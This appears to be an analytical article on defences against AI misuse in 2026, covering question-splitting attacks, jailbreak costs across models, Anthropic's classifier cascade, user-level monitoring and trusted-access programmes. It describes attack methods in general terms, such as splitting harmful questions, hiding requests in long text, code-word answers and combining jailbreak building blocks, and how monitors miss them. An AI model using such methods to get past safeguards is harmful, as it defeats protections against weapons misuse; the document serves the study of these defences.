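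Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested how well this works. They needed questions that well-defended models refuse and weak models cannot answer, since otherwise an attacker would have no reason to go to the trouble. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from an existing test of hazardous knowledge to make them harder and more harmful. They kept questions that Claude models refused, that two weaker open-weight models usually got wrong, and on which several strong models agreed about the answer. About 1% of the candidates met these criteria, leaving 50 multiple-choice biology questions.

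A small open-weight model then acted as the attacker. It broke each question into harmless-looking parts, sent them to a stronger and better-defended model, and combined the answers. Brown and colleagues compared this method with asking the questions directly and with four existing jailbreaks.

| Model under attack | Correct when asked directly | Correct with the best jailbreak | Correct with the question split up |
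|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 67% | 66% |
| OpenAI o3 | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |

Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the lowest scores reflect refusals. Splitting the question helped most against GPT-5, which resisted the jailbreaks best. Better refusal training may therefore push attackers towards splitting questions, which would make monitoring users over time more important.

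The result is limited because answering a multiple-choice question is much easier than making a weapon. The gains were also smaller on 15 computer security questions, partly because the models refused fewer of them to begin with. And the gains depended on how weak the attacker's own model was. Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model, got 73% of the biology questions right on its own and did no better with help from GPT-5.

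### Tracking a user over time

Brown and colleagues also measured how well a defender could detect these attacks. They used AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A standard safety classifier scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the split-up questions. After extra training on examples of the same attacks, it scored 0.89 on jailbreaks and 0.76 on split-up questions.

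Brown and colleagues then tried judging users instead of single prompts. Showing a monitor each user's most recent requests works badly when harmful ones are rare, because harmless requests soon push them out of view. They instead kept a short file on each user, containing up to 30 of the most suspicious requests the user had ever made. A model read the file and decided whether the requests added up to misuse. With the trained classifier as the judge, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. With Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. This suggests that the judge has to be good at reasoning about how the requests fit together, and that monitors built on 2026 models might do considerably better.

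False alarms remained a serious problem. Brown and colleagues set the detectors to catch 90% of the harmful cases in a test where 1% of the attackers' requests were harmful. Only 1.5% of the alarms about single prompts were correct, compared with 13% of the alarms about users. That is a large improvement, but about seven in eight alarms about users were still about innocent people. The share of false alarms would be higher on a real service if attackers were rarer among its customers than in the test.

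A separate service would also produce fewer false alarms, an advantage the Redwood arithmetic leaves out. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. On a public product with ten attackers among a million users, it would catch nine attackers and wrongly flag about 10,000 innocent people. If the same ten attackers had to join a biology service with 20,000 customers, it would still catch nine but wrongly flag only about 200 others, few enough for human experts to investigate properly.

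Past investigations show that a developer can piece together a project from scattered requests. In the conventional weapons cases that Anthropic described in September 2026, the people involved spread their work over many sessions so that no single session revealed the full purpose. The company discovered them through wider investigations of suspected weapons work and banned every account it could link to them. Filters helped in another case, where a single blocked request about a virus led investigators to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to Claude. These cases aren't enough to estimate q, because nobody knows how many similar projects went unnoticed.

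### How companies sort their users in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI now sell different levels of access to different customers and have both moved some way towards the Redwood plan. In the public Fable 5.2, flagged requests about computer security still go to Claude Opus 4.8 in most applications, but those about biology go to the newer Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Security teams and life scientists whose work is hindered by the safeguards can apply for lighter ones through one of two verification programmes.

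These programmes also give access to Mythos 5.2, a less restricted version of the same model as Fable. Where Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives separate scores for the two, the scores differ because Fable's safeguards intervene on some tasks. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, so the safeguards lowered the score only slightly, although they would affect a virologist more.

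Another arrangement lets customers benefit from the model without talking to it. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that a security product would use Mythos 5 to scan a customer's own code and return a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer cannot ask the model for a working attack. This limits what an impostor could gain, though a list of flaws would still be useful to someone who had stolen the code.

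OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for security professionals, in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that by April the company was relying less on limiting what its models do and more on checking who uses them. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. In August, The Hacker News (2026) reported that OpenAI had set up two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models with fewer restrictions on security work. A more specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, went to a group of trusted customers.

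OpenAI's biology programme looks more like Redwood's separate service. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a specialised model that only approved organisations can use. These organisations must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have rules and staff to prevent misuse, and restrict the model to approved people in a secure environment. Another tier, described in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, lets vetted organisations use the company's general models for biology.

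These arrangements omit an important part of the Redwood plan, in which Greenblatt and Shlegeris wanted the general model to know little biology so that an attacker would gain little by breaking its defences. Fable 5.2, the public model, has the same knowledge as Mythos 5.2 but stronger filters. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5.2 could therefore give an unverified user much of what Anthropic reserves for approved laboratories. Trusted access makes strict filters easier to justify, since legitimate researchers can apply for the less restricted model, but the public model still depends on those filters.

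### Privacy

Monitoring over time requires the developer to keep what users write. Anthropic's 30-day storage rule is awkward for a drug company with unpublished results or a security firm with a list of its clients' weaknesses. Under the Redwood plan, auditors would also read some of this material. If they see 0.1% of requests, a biologist who sends 1,000 unremarkable ones can expect them to read about one.

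Greenblatt and Shlegeris accept this loss of privacy. They suggest removing some personal details before an audit, but mainly want users to understand that requests to powerful models are not private, much like emails to a contractor. Companies have been slower to insist on this. Some business customers have agreements that the developer will keep none of their data. Anthropic found that the platform for life scientists had used a service with no data retention to hide what its users were writing. Botcrawl reported OpenAI's warning that it may limit access to its more permissive models where it cannot see how customers use them.

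Anthropic proposes to run automated monitoring on data that stays on the customer's own systems. This could remove much of the conflict between privacy and monitoring, but the system is not yet available. Until it is, Anthropic lets eligible customers keep using Fable 5.2 without data retention, so monitoring still has gaps.

Identity checks create another store of sensitive information. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reported that Anthropic asks for a government ID and a live selfie before it unlocks some features. A partner company, Persona, handles the check, and Anthropic promises not to train models on the data.

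### Legitimate researchers left outside

Vetting is easiest for large, established organisations. OpenAI first offered GPT-Rosalind only to business customers in the United States, and eligible organisations elsewhere could not apply until nearly five months later. A university laboratory in a poorer country may have good scientists but no compliance department. Independent researchers are worse off in biology than in computer security, where OpenAI lets individuals verify themselves.

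The developer's choices also affect competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that the two companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools, in a field where talent, data and infrastructure used to matter most. A small security firm that doesn't get approval may lose customers to one that does. Fable 5 also drew a backlash from AI researchers at its launch because it rerouted questions about biology, chemistry and security, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

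The companies have responded by blocking fewer harmless requests and admitting more applicants. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explained that the large cut in Fable's biology blocks in August was mainly meant to help people with everyday questions, such as how to read a laboratory result. The cut also means that fewer people need special approval. Products that return only a repair or an alert can be offered to even more people, because the developer doesn't have to trust each user with the model itself.

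### Fake, stolen and shared accounts

The Redwood arithmetic counts an attacker as stopped at the first detection, but an attacker who can open another account can continue. At a 5% detection rate, someone who makes 100 harmful requests and replaces each banned account will lose about five accounts and get almost everything they wanted. Spreading requests over several accounts also leaves less evidence in each user's file.

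Fake accounts are available in large numbers. Anthropic traced one campaign to copy Claude's abilities to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, who had used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned that pool, the operators quickly moved to another. A large company can afford this more easily than a lone bioterrorist, but resellers spread the cost among their customers. One account that Anthropic investigated was passing on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers, and monitoring that treats each account as one person would misinterpret that activity. The operator of the platform for life scientists returned within days of a ban, and within weeks was using subscriptions registered to new identities. Criminals have also used access keys stolen from legitimate customers.

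High ban totals are poor evidence of success. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 1.45 million accounts banned for violations of every kind in the second half of 2025, but the number of people behind them could be much smaller.

Brown and colleagues reply that switching accounts is difficult and risky for the attacker, who needs new payment details and perhaps new identity documents, and whose switching may form a pattern the developer can detect. Stronger checks make switching harder, especially if they apply only to the most dangerous abilities. For example, if each account had to belong to a biology laboratory, an attacker who wanted five accounts would have to invent five convincing laboratories, each with a history and a named person in charge, which would be much harder than creating five throwaway email addresses.

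A genuine laboratory is harder to screen out. The scientists in Anthropic's biology cases used false or hidden identities mainly because the company does not serve their regions, and at least one worked at a credible institution. Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. It concluded that a filter cannot reliably judge intent in such technical work, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. But a state weapons programme can supply a passport and a university address, so these cannot establish intent either, and the developer would still have to work out from the requests what the research was for.

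## The view that defences move or postpone the risk

Sceptics doubt that better defences on one model lower the total risk by much. A person whom Anthropic bans can open an account with another company the same day. The safety case and the Redwood plan both concern one developer's model, and neither covers what a blocked attacker does next. Some sceptics expect attackers to switch to another model, and others expect them to wait until the ability is widely available. Sceptics also argue that good defences may encourage developers to release more dangerous models, or distract them from leaving the dangerous knowledge out.

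### Switching to another model

FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that attackers refused by one model will probably try several more. Some will give up or settle for a less harmful plan, and others will attract the attention of security staff, but the rest will continue until they find a model they can break. Security therefore depends heavily on the weakest models that are both highly capable and easy to access. FAR.AI's testers found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest models they tried, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of these jailbreaks used parts that anyone could find in public forums and code repositories in about fifteen minutes.

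If k models have the ability an attacker needs, the attacker pays the lowest of their evasion costs:

**C = min(c₁, c₂, …, c_k)**

Suppose one model costs $14,000 to jailbreak and an equally useful one costs $58, close to the range FAR.AI reported. C is then $58. Doubling the first model's cost would leave C unchanged, while raising the second's to $5,000 would make misuse 86 times as expensive. Open-weight models can lower C further. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, helped with 0.3% of harmful requests when they asked directly, but with up to 99.4% when they used a short, reusable piece of text.

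The formula treats all k models as equally useful, which favours the sceptics' case. Suppose instead, to use invented numbers, that an attacker has a 5% chance of success without AI, 12% with a weaker model and 20% with a stronger one. If the weaker model has no defences, perfect defences on the stronger one cut the attacker's chance from 20% to 12%. The real gain is 8 percentage points, although a developer that used a world without AI as its baseline would claim 15. The gain shrinks as the weaker model improves, and disappears once the two models are equally useful to the attacker.

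The order in which companies act also matters, because one company's good defences make the next company's more useful. Once the stronger model is secure, perfect defences on the weaker one lower the risk by 7 percentage points, to 5%. If the weaker model's developer had acted first, its defences would have achieved nothing, since every attacker would have used the stronger model.

FAR.AI draws a similar conclusion and wants companies with weak defences to catch up. Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards lists attacks that a leading model should withstand and relies only on defences that some developer already runs. Governments could require the models they buy to meet it. FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, was until recently fairly pessimistic about building effective defences against misuse, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* Anthropic's chief executive, Dario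 Amodei, expects competition to help, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that other companies become more interested in a safety practice once they lose job candidates over it. But the gap between companies remained in November, when Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single attempt would break the chemical weapons safeguards at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon.

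The best reply to the displacement argument is that switching models takes effort, and some attackers will not bother. If one blocked attacker in five stops at the first refusal, a company with good defences prevents a fifth of the attempts that would have used its model, even if the next model has no defences. In its article, FAR.AI accepts that some attackers give up but does not estimate how many.

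Better defences at one company would leave total risk unchanged only if every blocked attacker found another model that was just as useful, got its help with little extra effort or expense, and escaped notice on the way. Total risk could rise if the attackers moved somewhere less visible. Someone who gives up on Claude and downloads an open-weight model, for example, leaves no record with any developer. How serious that loss would be depends on how often Anthropic had been catching such people.

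### Waiting until the ability spreads

Even if every company met FAR.AI's standard, attackers could wait. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why an ability that only the richest developers have today will reach many others later. Suppose a developer spends i dollars on the computation for training a model. The price of hardware determines how many operations b that money buys, and the quality of the algorithms determines the performance p that those operations produce:

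**b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i))**

As both functions improve over time, a given level of performance gets cheaper, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and a given budget buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

By some estimates, the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation needed for one image recognition task every nine months. Together, these rates divide the cost of training a model to a given level of performance by about 3.6 each year. At that rate, a dangerous ability that first cost $100 million to train would cost about $28 million to reproduce after one year, $8 million after two and $620,000 after four. The rates for language models may well be different, but the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell at a similar rate, from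 over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

Attackers can get the same ability once one developer reaches it and publishes the weights. This can happen much sooner than they could afford to train a model themselves, as AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag for computer attack suggests.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that governments can follow the most advanced AI by watching the few companies with the largest computing clusters. Stopping novices from engineering smallpox is harder, because the level of AI ability they need stays the same while the cost of reaching it keeps falling. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, and controls would become both more invasive and less effective.

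Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though weapon makers depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

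Defences can still be useful on this view. Toner calls the preparation window an "adaptation buffer", and wants governments and companies to use it. They could screen orders for synthetic DNA, develop vaccines that work against many pathogens, stockpile protective equipment, and help the operators of critical infrastructure rework their security. She says the buffer can be lengthened by delaying wide access to an ability or by predicting dangerous abilities earlier. She supports limited measures to delay access, including the existing practice of keeping the most advanced models private for a time. In 2025 she thought the warning about models that could help novices make known pathogens was already clear enough for preparations to begin.

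When a company sells its most capable model to the public, this buffer depends on jailbreak defences. If an easy universal jailbreak appears on launch day, attackers have the ability from then on, however far behind open-weight models are. Defences can also make open-weight models take longer to catch up. Fable 5 passes requests that look like distillation attempts to a weaker model, partly because Anthropic fears that someone could train a nearly equal model on Fable 5's answers and release it without safeguards.

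Pilz and colleagues argue that the performance effect keeps the richest developers ahead, so defenders with access to their models may find software flaws before attackers with weaker models can exploit them. But this advantage shrinks in any field where performance is close to its ceiling, and in biotechnology even a better model may not protect people from someone using a weaker one. Toner also warns that the buffer might be too short, or the preparations too difficult. A new technique might suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving defenders no warning period.

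Better defences would leave total risk unchanged if attackers lost nothing by waiting and later made up for the attacks they had delayed, and if nobody used the time to prepare. If attackers instead carried out only as many attacks each year as they would have anyway once the ability spread, the delay would still reduce the total number of attacks. Defences could raise the risk if they delayed defenders more than attackers. For example, a filter might stop a hospital's security staff from testing their own network while a criminal waited for an open-weight model. The hospital would then be no better prepared when that model arrived.

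### Releasing more dangerous models

Better defences could also fail to reduce risk if they lead companies to release dangerous models they would otherwise have withheld, as Anthropic's decisions suggest. In April 2026 the company gave Claude Mythos Preview, its first Mythos-class model, only to a limited group of security organisations and infrastructure providers. It hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough. In the month before it launched Fable 5, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). By June it judged the safeguards robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

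Better defences thus brought a more dangerous model onto the public market. To see how this could raise the risk, let H be the yearly harm a model would cause if the developer released it without defences, and b the share of that harm that remains with defences. Suppose the developer releases a model whenever H × b is no higher than some limit. If the developer halves b, it can release a model with twice the H and stay within the limit.

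Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model would cause 100 units of harm a year without defences (H = 100) and its defences let through 5% of that harm (b = 5%), while a second model has H = 200 and b = 2.5%. Each causes 5 units of harm a year. If there is also a 2% chance that the defences fail completely for the whole year, the expected harm is 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 100 = 6.9 units for the first model and 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 200 = 8.9 units for the second. The second model's expected harm is 29% higher, even though its defences are better.

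Theft of the weights is one way the defences can fail completely, but it supports the argument less well, because a thief can steal a model that the company has never sold. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview before it had safeguards it considered good enough for public release, so such safeguards were evidently not a condition for training it. They may still affect training indirectly, since a company that expects to sell a model widely can afford to spend more on training it.

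A statement by Amodei on 30 November 2026 provides a test of this view. He said that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. In October, Amodei had defended the company's record by saying that it held Mythos back for four months (Constantin, 2026, *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*).

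The pause confirms that Anthropic's releases depend on its defences, since better classifiers will allow it to sell more capable models. But it also shows that the company sometimes decides its defences are not good enough and accepts a commercial cost. Its standard appears to rise with the model's ability, which should at least keep H × b from growing. However, the pause may not last if competitors keep releasing models. Johnson reports that Amodei also suggested Anthropic would not hold back alone while others overtook it.

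This argument applies best to careful companies, because better defences can allow them to release a model they would otherwise hold back. If a company would release the model anyway, better defences only make it safer. SpaceXAI may be closer to this second kind of company, as Grok 4.5 was on sale with defences that FAR.AI broke for $58.

One reply is to make release depend on tests that the developer does not control. Amodei has argued that governments should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). After the events of June, Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to important new models and their safeguards. But a test that measured only the strength of the filters would not solve the problem in the example, because the model with H = 200 has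 the better filters. The tests would also have to cover what happens if every defence fails, and passing them would have to require better protection, for instance against theft, as models become more dangerous.

The export controls that took Fable 5 off the market in June were an intervention of this kind. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's defences and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After learning of their report, the government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no details of its concern, but that the company understood it to be about a jailbreak. A senior official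 blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

According to Anthropic, the jailbreak provided very little new ability. The company said several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the order removed an ability that anyone could still get elsewhere, and it also cut off the defenders who were using Mythos 5. To avoid this, a regulator would have to assess how much a jailbroken model adds to what is already available, as well as whether a jailbreak exists.

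Under this argument, total risk stays the same if developers let H grow just fast enough to cancel the improvement in b. It rises if H grows faster than that, or if complete failure is likely enough to matter, as in the example. It falls if developers would have released the same model without the better defences.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Some safety researchers think developers should keep the most dangerous knowledge out of their general models instead of relying on filters to block access to it. Greenblatt and Shlegeris proposed this for biology as part of the Redwood plan. If a model lacks this knowledge, a user cannot extract it with a jailbreak, and neither can a thief who steals the model or a contractor who uses it while the filters are off.

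Removing dangerous knowledge from a model can hurt legitimate users. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a GovAI paper, describes a "misuse-use tradeoff" in which measures that act earlier, on a model's abilities, tend to be blunter than measures that limit or respond to the harm. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 made parts of its drug design work about ten times faster, and that one study produced strong drug candidates for 9 of 14 protein targets. Removing enough biology to stop a skilled weapon maker might also remove some of this ability. A developer that uses filters can give a vetted laboratory the full model and later narrow the filters for everyone. If it removes the knowledge instead, it has to train and maintain a second model for that laboratory, as Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggested.

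GovAI considers restricting a model's abilities most justified when the possible harm is very large, other measures do not work well enough alone, and the restriction can be precise. Biological weapons clearly meet the first condition. It is less clear that the restriction can be precise, because some dangerous abilities come from general skill in biology or programming. An attacker might also supply missing facts by giving the model a few scientific papers.

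Removing knowledge from one company's model does not prevent displacement either, because attackers can switch to another company's model that still has it. Removal is most clearly useful for open-weight models, whose developers cannot rely on filters or account bans.

Better filters would raise the total risk here only if they led a developer to keep knowledge it could have removed effectively, and then failed often enough to allow more harm than removal would have. If the developer would have kept the knowledge anyway, better filters can only help. A developer could also combine the two methods, for example by leaving out the details of dangerous viruses that few customers need and using filters for the rest of virology.

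## How hard current defences are to break

All three views of jailbreak defences depend on how long those defences hold. Since 2025, testers have tried to measure this by paying people to attack a model, timing how long experts take to break one, and running many known attacks automatically. Skilled people now need many hours to break the best-defended models on the most dangerous subjects. Jailbreaks built from material on public forums still work on other leading models.

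### Anthropic's classifiers in 2025

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described a pair of filters, one for users' requests and one for the model's answers. A "constitution" lists what the filters should allow and block. It permits recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Anthropic used Claude to turn these rules into many invented requests and answers, translated some into other languages, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained the filters on the results. If a new kind of attack appears, the company can change the rules and generate new examples.

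Anthropic first tested a prototype set of filters on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company gave outside testers ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all of them. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and was expensive to run, so Anthropic built a more practical version and tested it automatically with 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts. The new filters cut the share of prompts that worked on Claude from 86% to 4.4%. They raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, though the increase in refusals was too small to be statistically significant in a sample of 5,000.

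In February 2025 Anthropic opened a week-long public challenge to jailbreak a model into answering eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal. The 339 participants who got at least one answer spent about 3,700 hours between them.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions in a laboratory to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas on a real product it could investigate the most persistent users and fix the weaknesses they found. Still, participants offered a $20,000 prize found a universal jailbreak against the fixed filters within a week.

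### The 2026 version

Further testing showed that attackers could get past separate input and output filters. They could scatter a harmful request through a long, harmless text, which the input filter would pass. They could also have the model answer in code words, which seemed harmless when the output filter checked the answer without the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic replaced the input filter with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the request while the model is still writing. The exchange classifier made code words easier to recognise but cost about 50% more to run.

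A two-stage cascade, similar to OpenAI's fast classifier and slower monitor, lowered the cost. The first stage can be oversensitive because its false alarms trigger a second check instead of a refusal.

In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the model's own activations. For each token (a word or part of a word), the probe computes a score

**z = w · a + b**

where a is the list of activations and the weights w and b come from training. A higher z means that the exchange is more likely to be harmful. Anthropic averages z over successive tokens so that one odd word does not trigger an alarm. The probe is cheap because the model has to compute the activations anyway. For one open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

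If the probe's score is high enough, a text classifier examines the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

**z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier**

Combining the probe with the text classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone, probably because their errors were less correlated than those of two text classifiers.

Testers tried to make each design answer eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as serious if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

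| Design | Serious jailbreaks | Attempts | Running cost (2025 design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version. They found the one serious jailbreak after 30 hours, and nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. Anthropic says the defence adds roughly 1% to the computation needed. The final version refused 0.05% of a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, compared with the 0.38% Anthropic reported in 2025. The table shows that a later build of the old design refused only 0.073%, so most of that improvement did not come from the new design.

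The evidence that the new system is cheaper is much stronger than the evidence that it is harder to break. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. Bounty programmes can also miss jailbreaks that better attackers would find. Testers in the programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts working outside it did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

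### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. On the earlier one, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that got answers to requests about biological misuse. On the later one, the expert had to invent a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer. By the time of the report, it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

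Those two systems do not represent the whole industry. Some recent models could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, and defences outside biology had improved much less. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's results, Davies (2025) said that breaking the defences took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. He also said that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

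In data from a public competition, more capable models were not much harder to break, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The UK AI Security Institute concludes that resistance depends mostly on how much work a developer puts into its defences.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

FAR.AI's July 2026 tests used the same attacks on four companies' models. According to *AI Security Leaderboard*, the testers broke known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

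The testers used 360 harmful requests, divided equally among five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and computer attacks. Half asked for technical details that have little legitimate use, and half stated a harmful aim openly. To save money, the testers tried each jailbreak on a few requests first and ran the full set only on those that did well. An answer counted as a success if automated graders found that it complied, addressed the request and contained at least half the harmful details on a checklist. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to pass FAR.AI's 75% threshold in at least one domain.

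| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

These costs are for a low-effort attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit and tries combinations at random. Someone without the toolkit would first have to build something like it, but an expert could do much better than random search. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-guided combinations were universal, so an experienced attacker could expect to succeed on the first or second attempt. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 46% were universal.

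Grok 4.5's resistance to jailbreaks also varies by domain. Finding a jailbreak that got it to help with computer attacks cost only $24. In biology, the expert-guided attacks had produced ten universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5. A would-be bioterrorist might therefore find Grok 4.5 considerably harder to use than the overall figure of $58 suggests.

Grading errors make the biology result less certain. People who checked 600 of the results found that the graders had counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes, including 33% of those in biology. If those errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only about 67% and would not count as universal. The errors must have been less even than that, because the testers found ten universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3, but the true numbers are probably higher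 than the published ones.

FAR.AI left out attacks that repeatedly query the model and adjust to its responses. It considers these particularly effective against the best-defended models, but too expensive to run at this scale. The $14,000 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore a lower limit on the cost of one kind of search. Even for random combinations, 1,000 failed attempts are statistically compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3%. The universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention for GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a model can resist every attack in this test and still be breakable.

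DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, is at the other extreme. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), attackers with little skill got past its safeguards 98–100% of the time in every domain. One public jailbreak written for the model's previous version worked without changes.

### Models of November 2026

Gray Swan, a company that runs public jailbreaking competitions, has tested newer models using a different measure. It estimates the chance that a single attempt gets a model to help with a chemical or biological weapon. For biological weapons, the estimate was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. All three estimates were slightly lower for chemical weapons.

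A low success rate per attempt gives limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 24 attempts on Astra in biology, or 11 on Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts are not independent, since a person who fails with one idea may also fail with variations of it. Repeated attempts may also get the account banned. One success gives only one answer, so these figures do not measure how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak.

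In Gray Swan's November competition, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8% broke a model. Break rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke any model, although the average participant sent more than 1,200 messages. People who enter such competitions are probably better at jailbreaking than most would-be criminals, so their failures support the argument that imperfect defences stop many people.

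### Why published success rates disagree

In July 2026, FAR.AI reported no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. That same month, researchers at the technology company Cisco reported getting information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation. Constantin (2026) reports in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that attack success rates reached 88% and no model was fully resistant. The two sets of results can both be right because FAR.AI's concern universal jailbreaks, while Cisco's show how often attacks succeeded.

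Getting one answer is much easier than finding a method that works repeatedly. In Anthropic's 2025 challenge, 13,960 people tried the system, 339 got at least one answer, four got answers to all eight questions, and one found a universal jailbreak. The filters could accurately be described as broken by hundreds of people or by one, depending on which result is counted.

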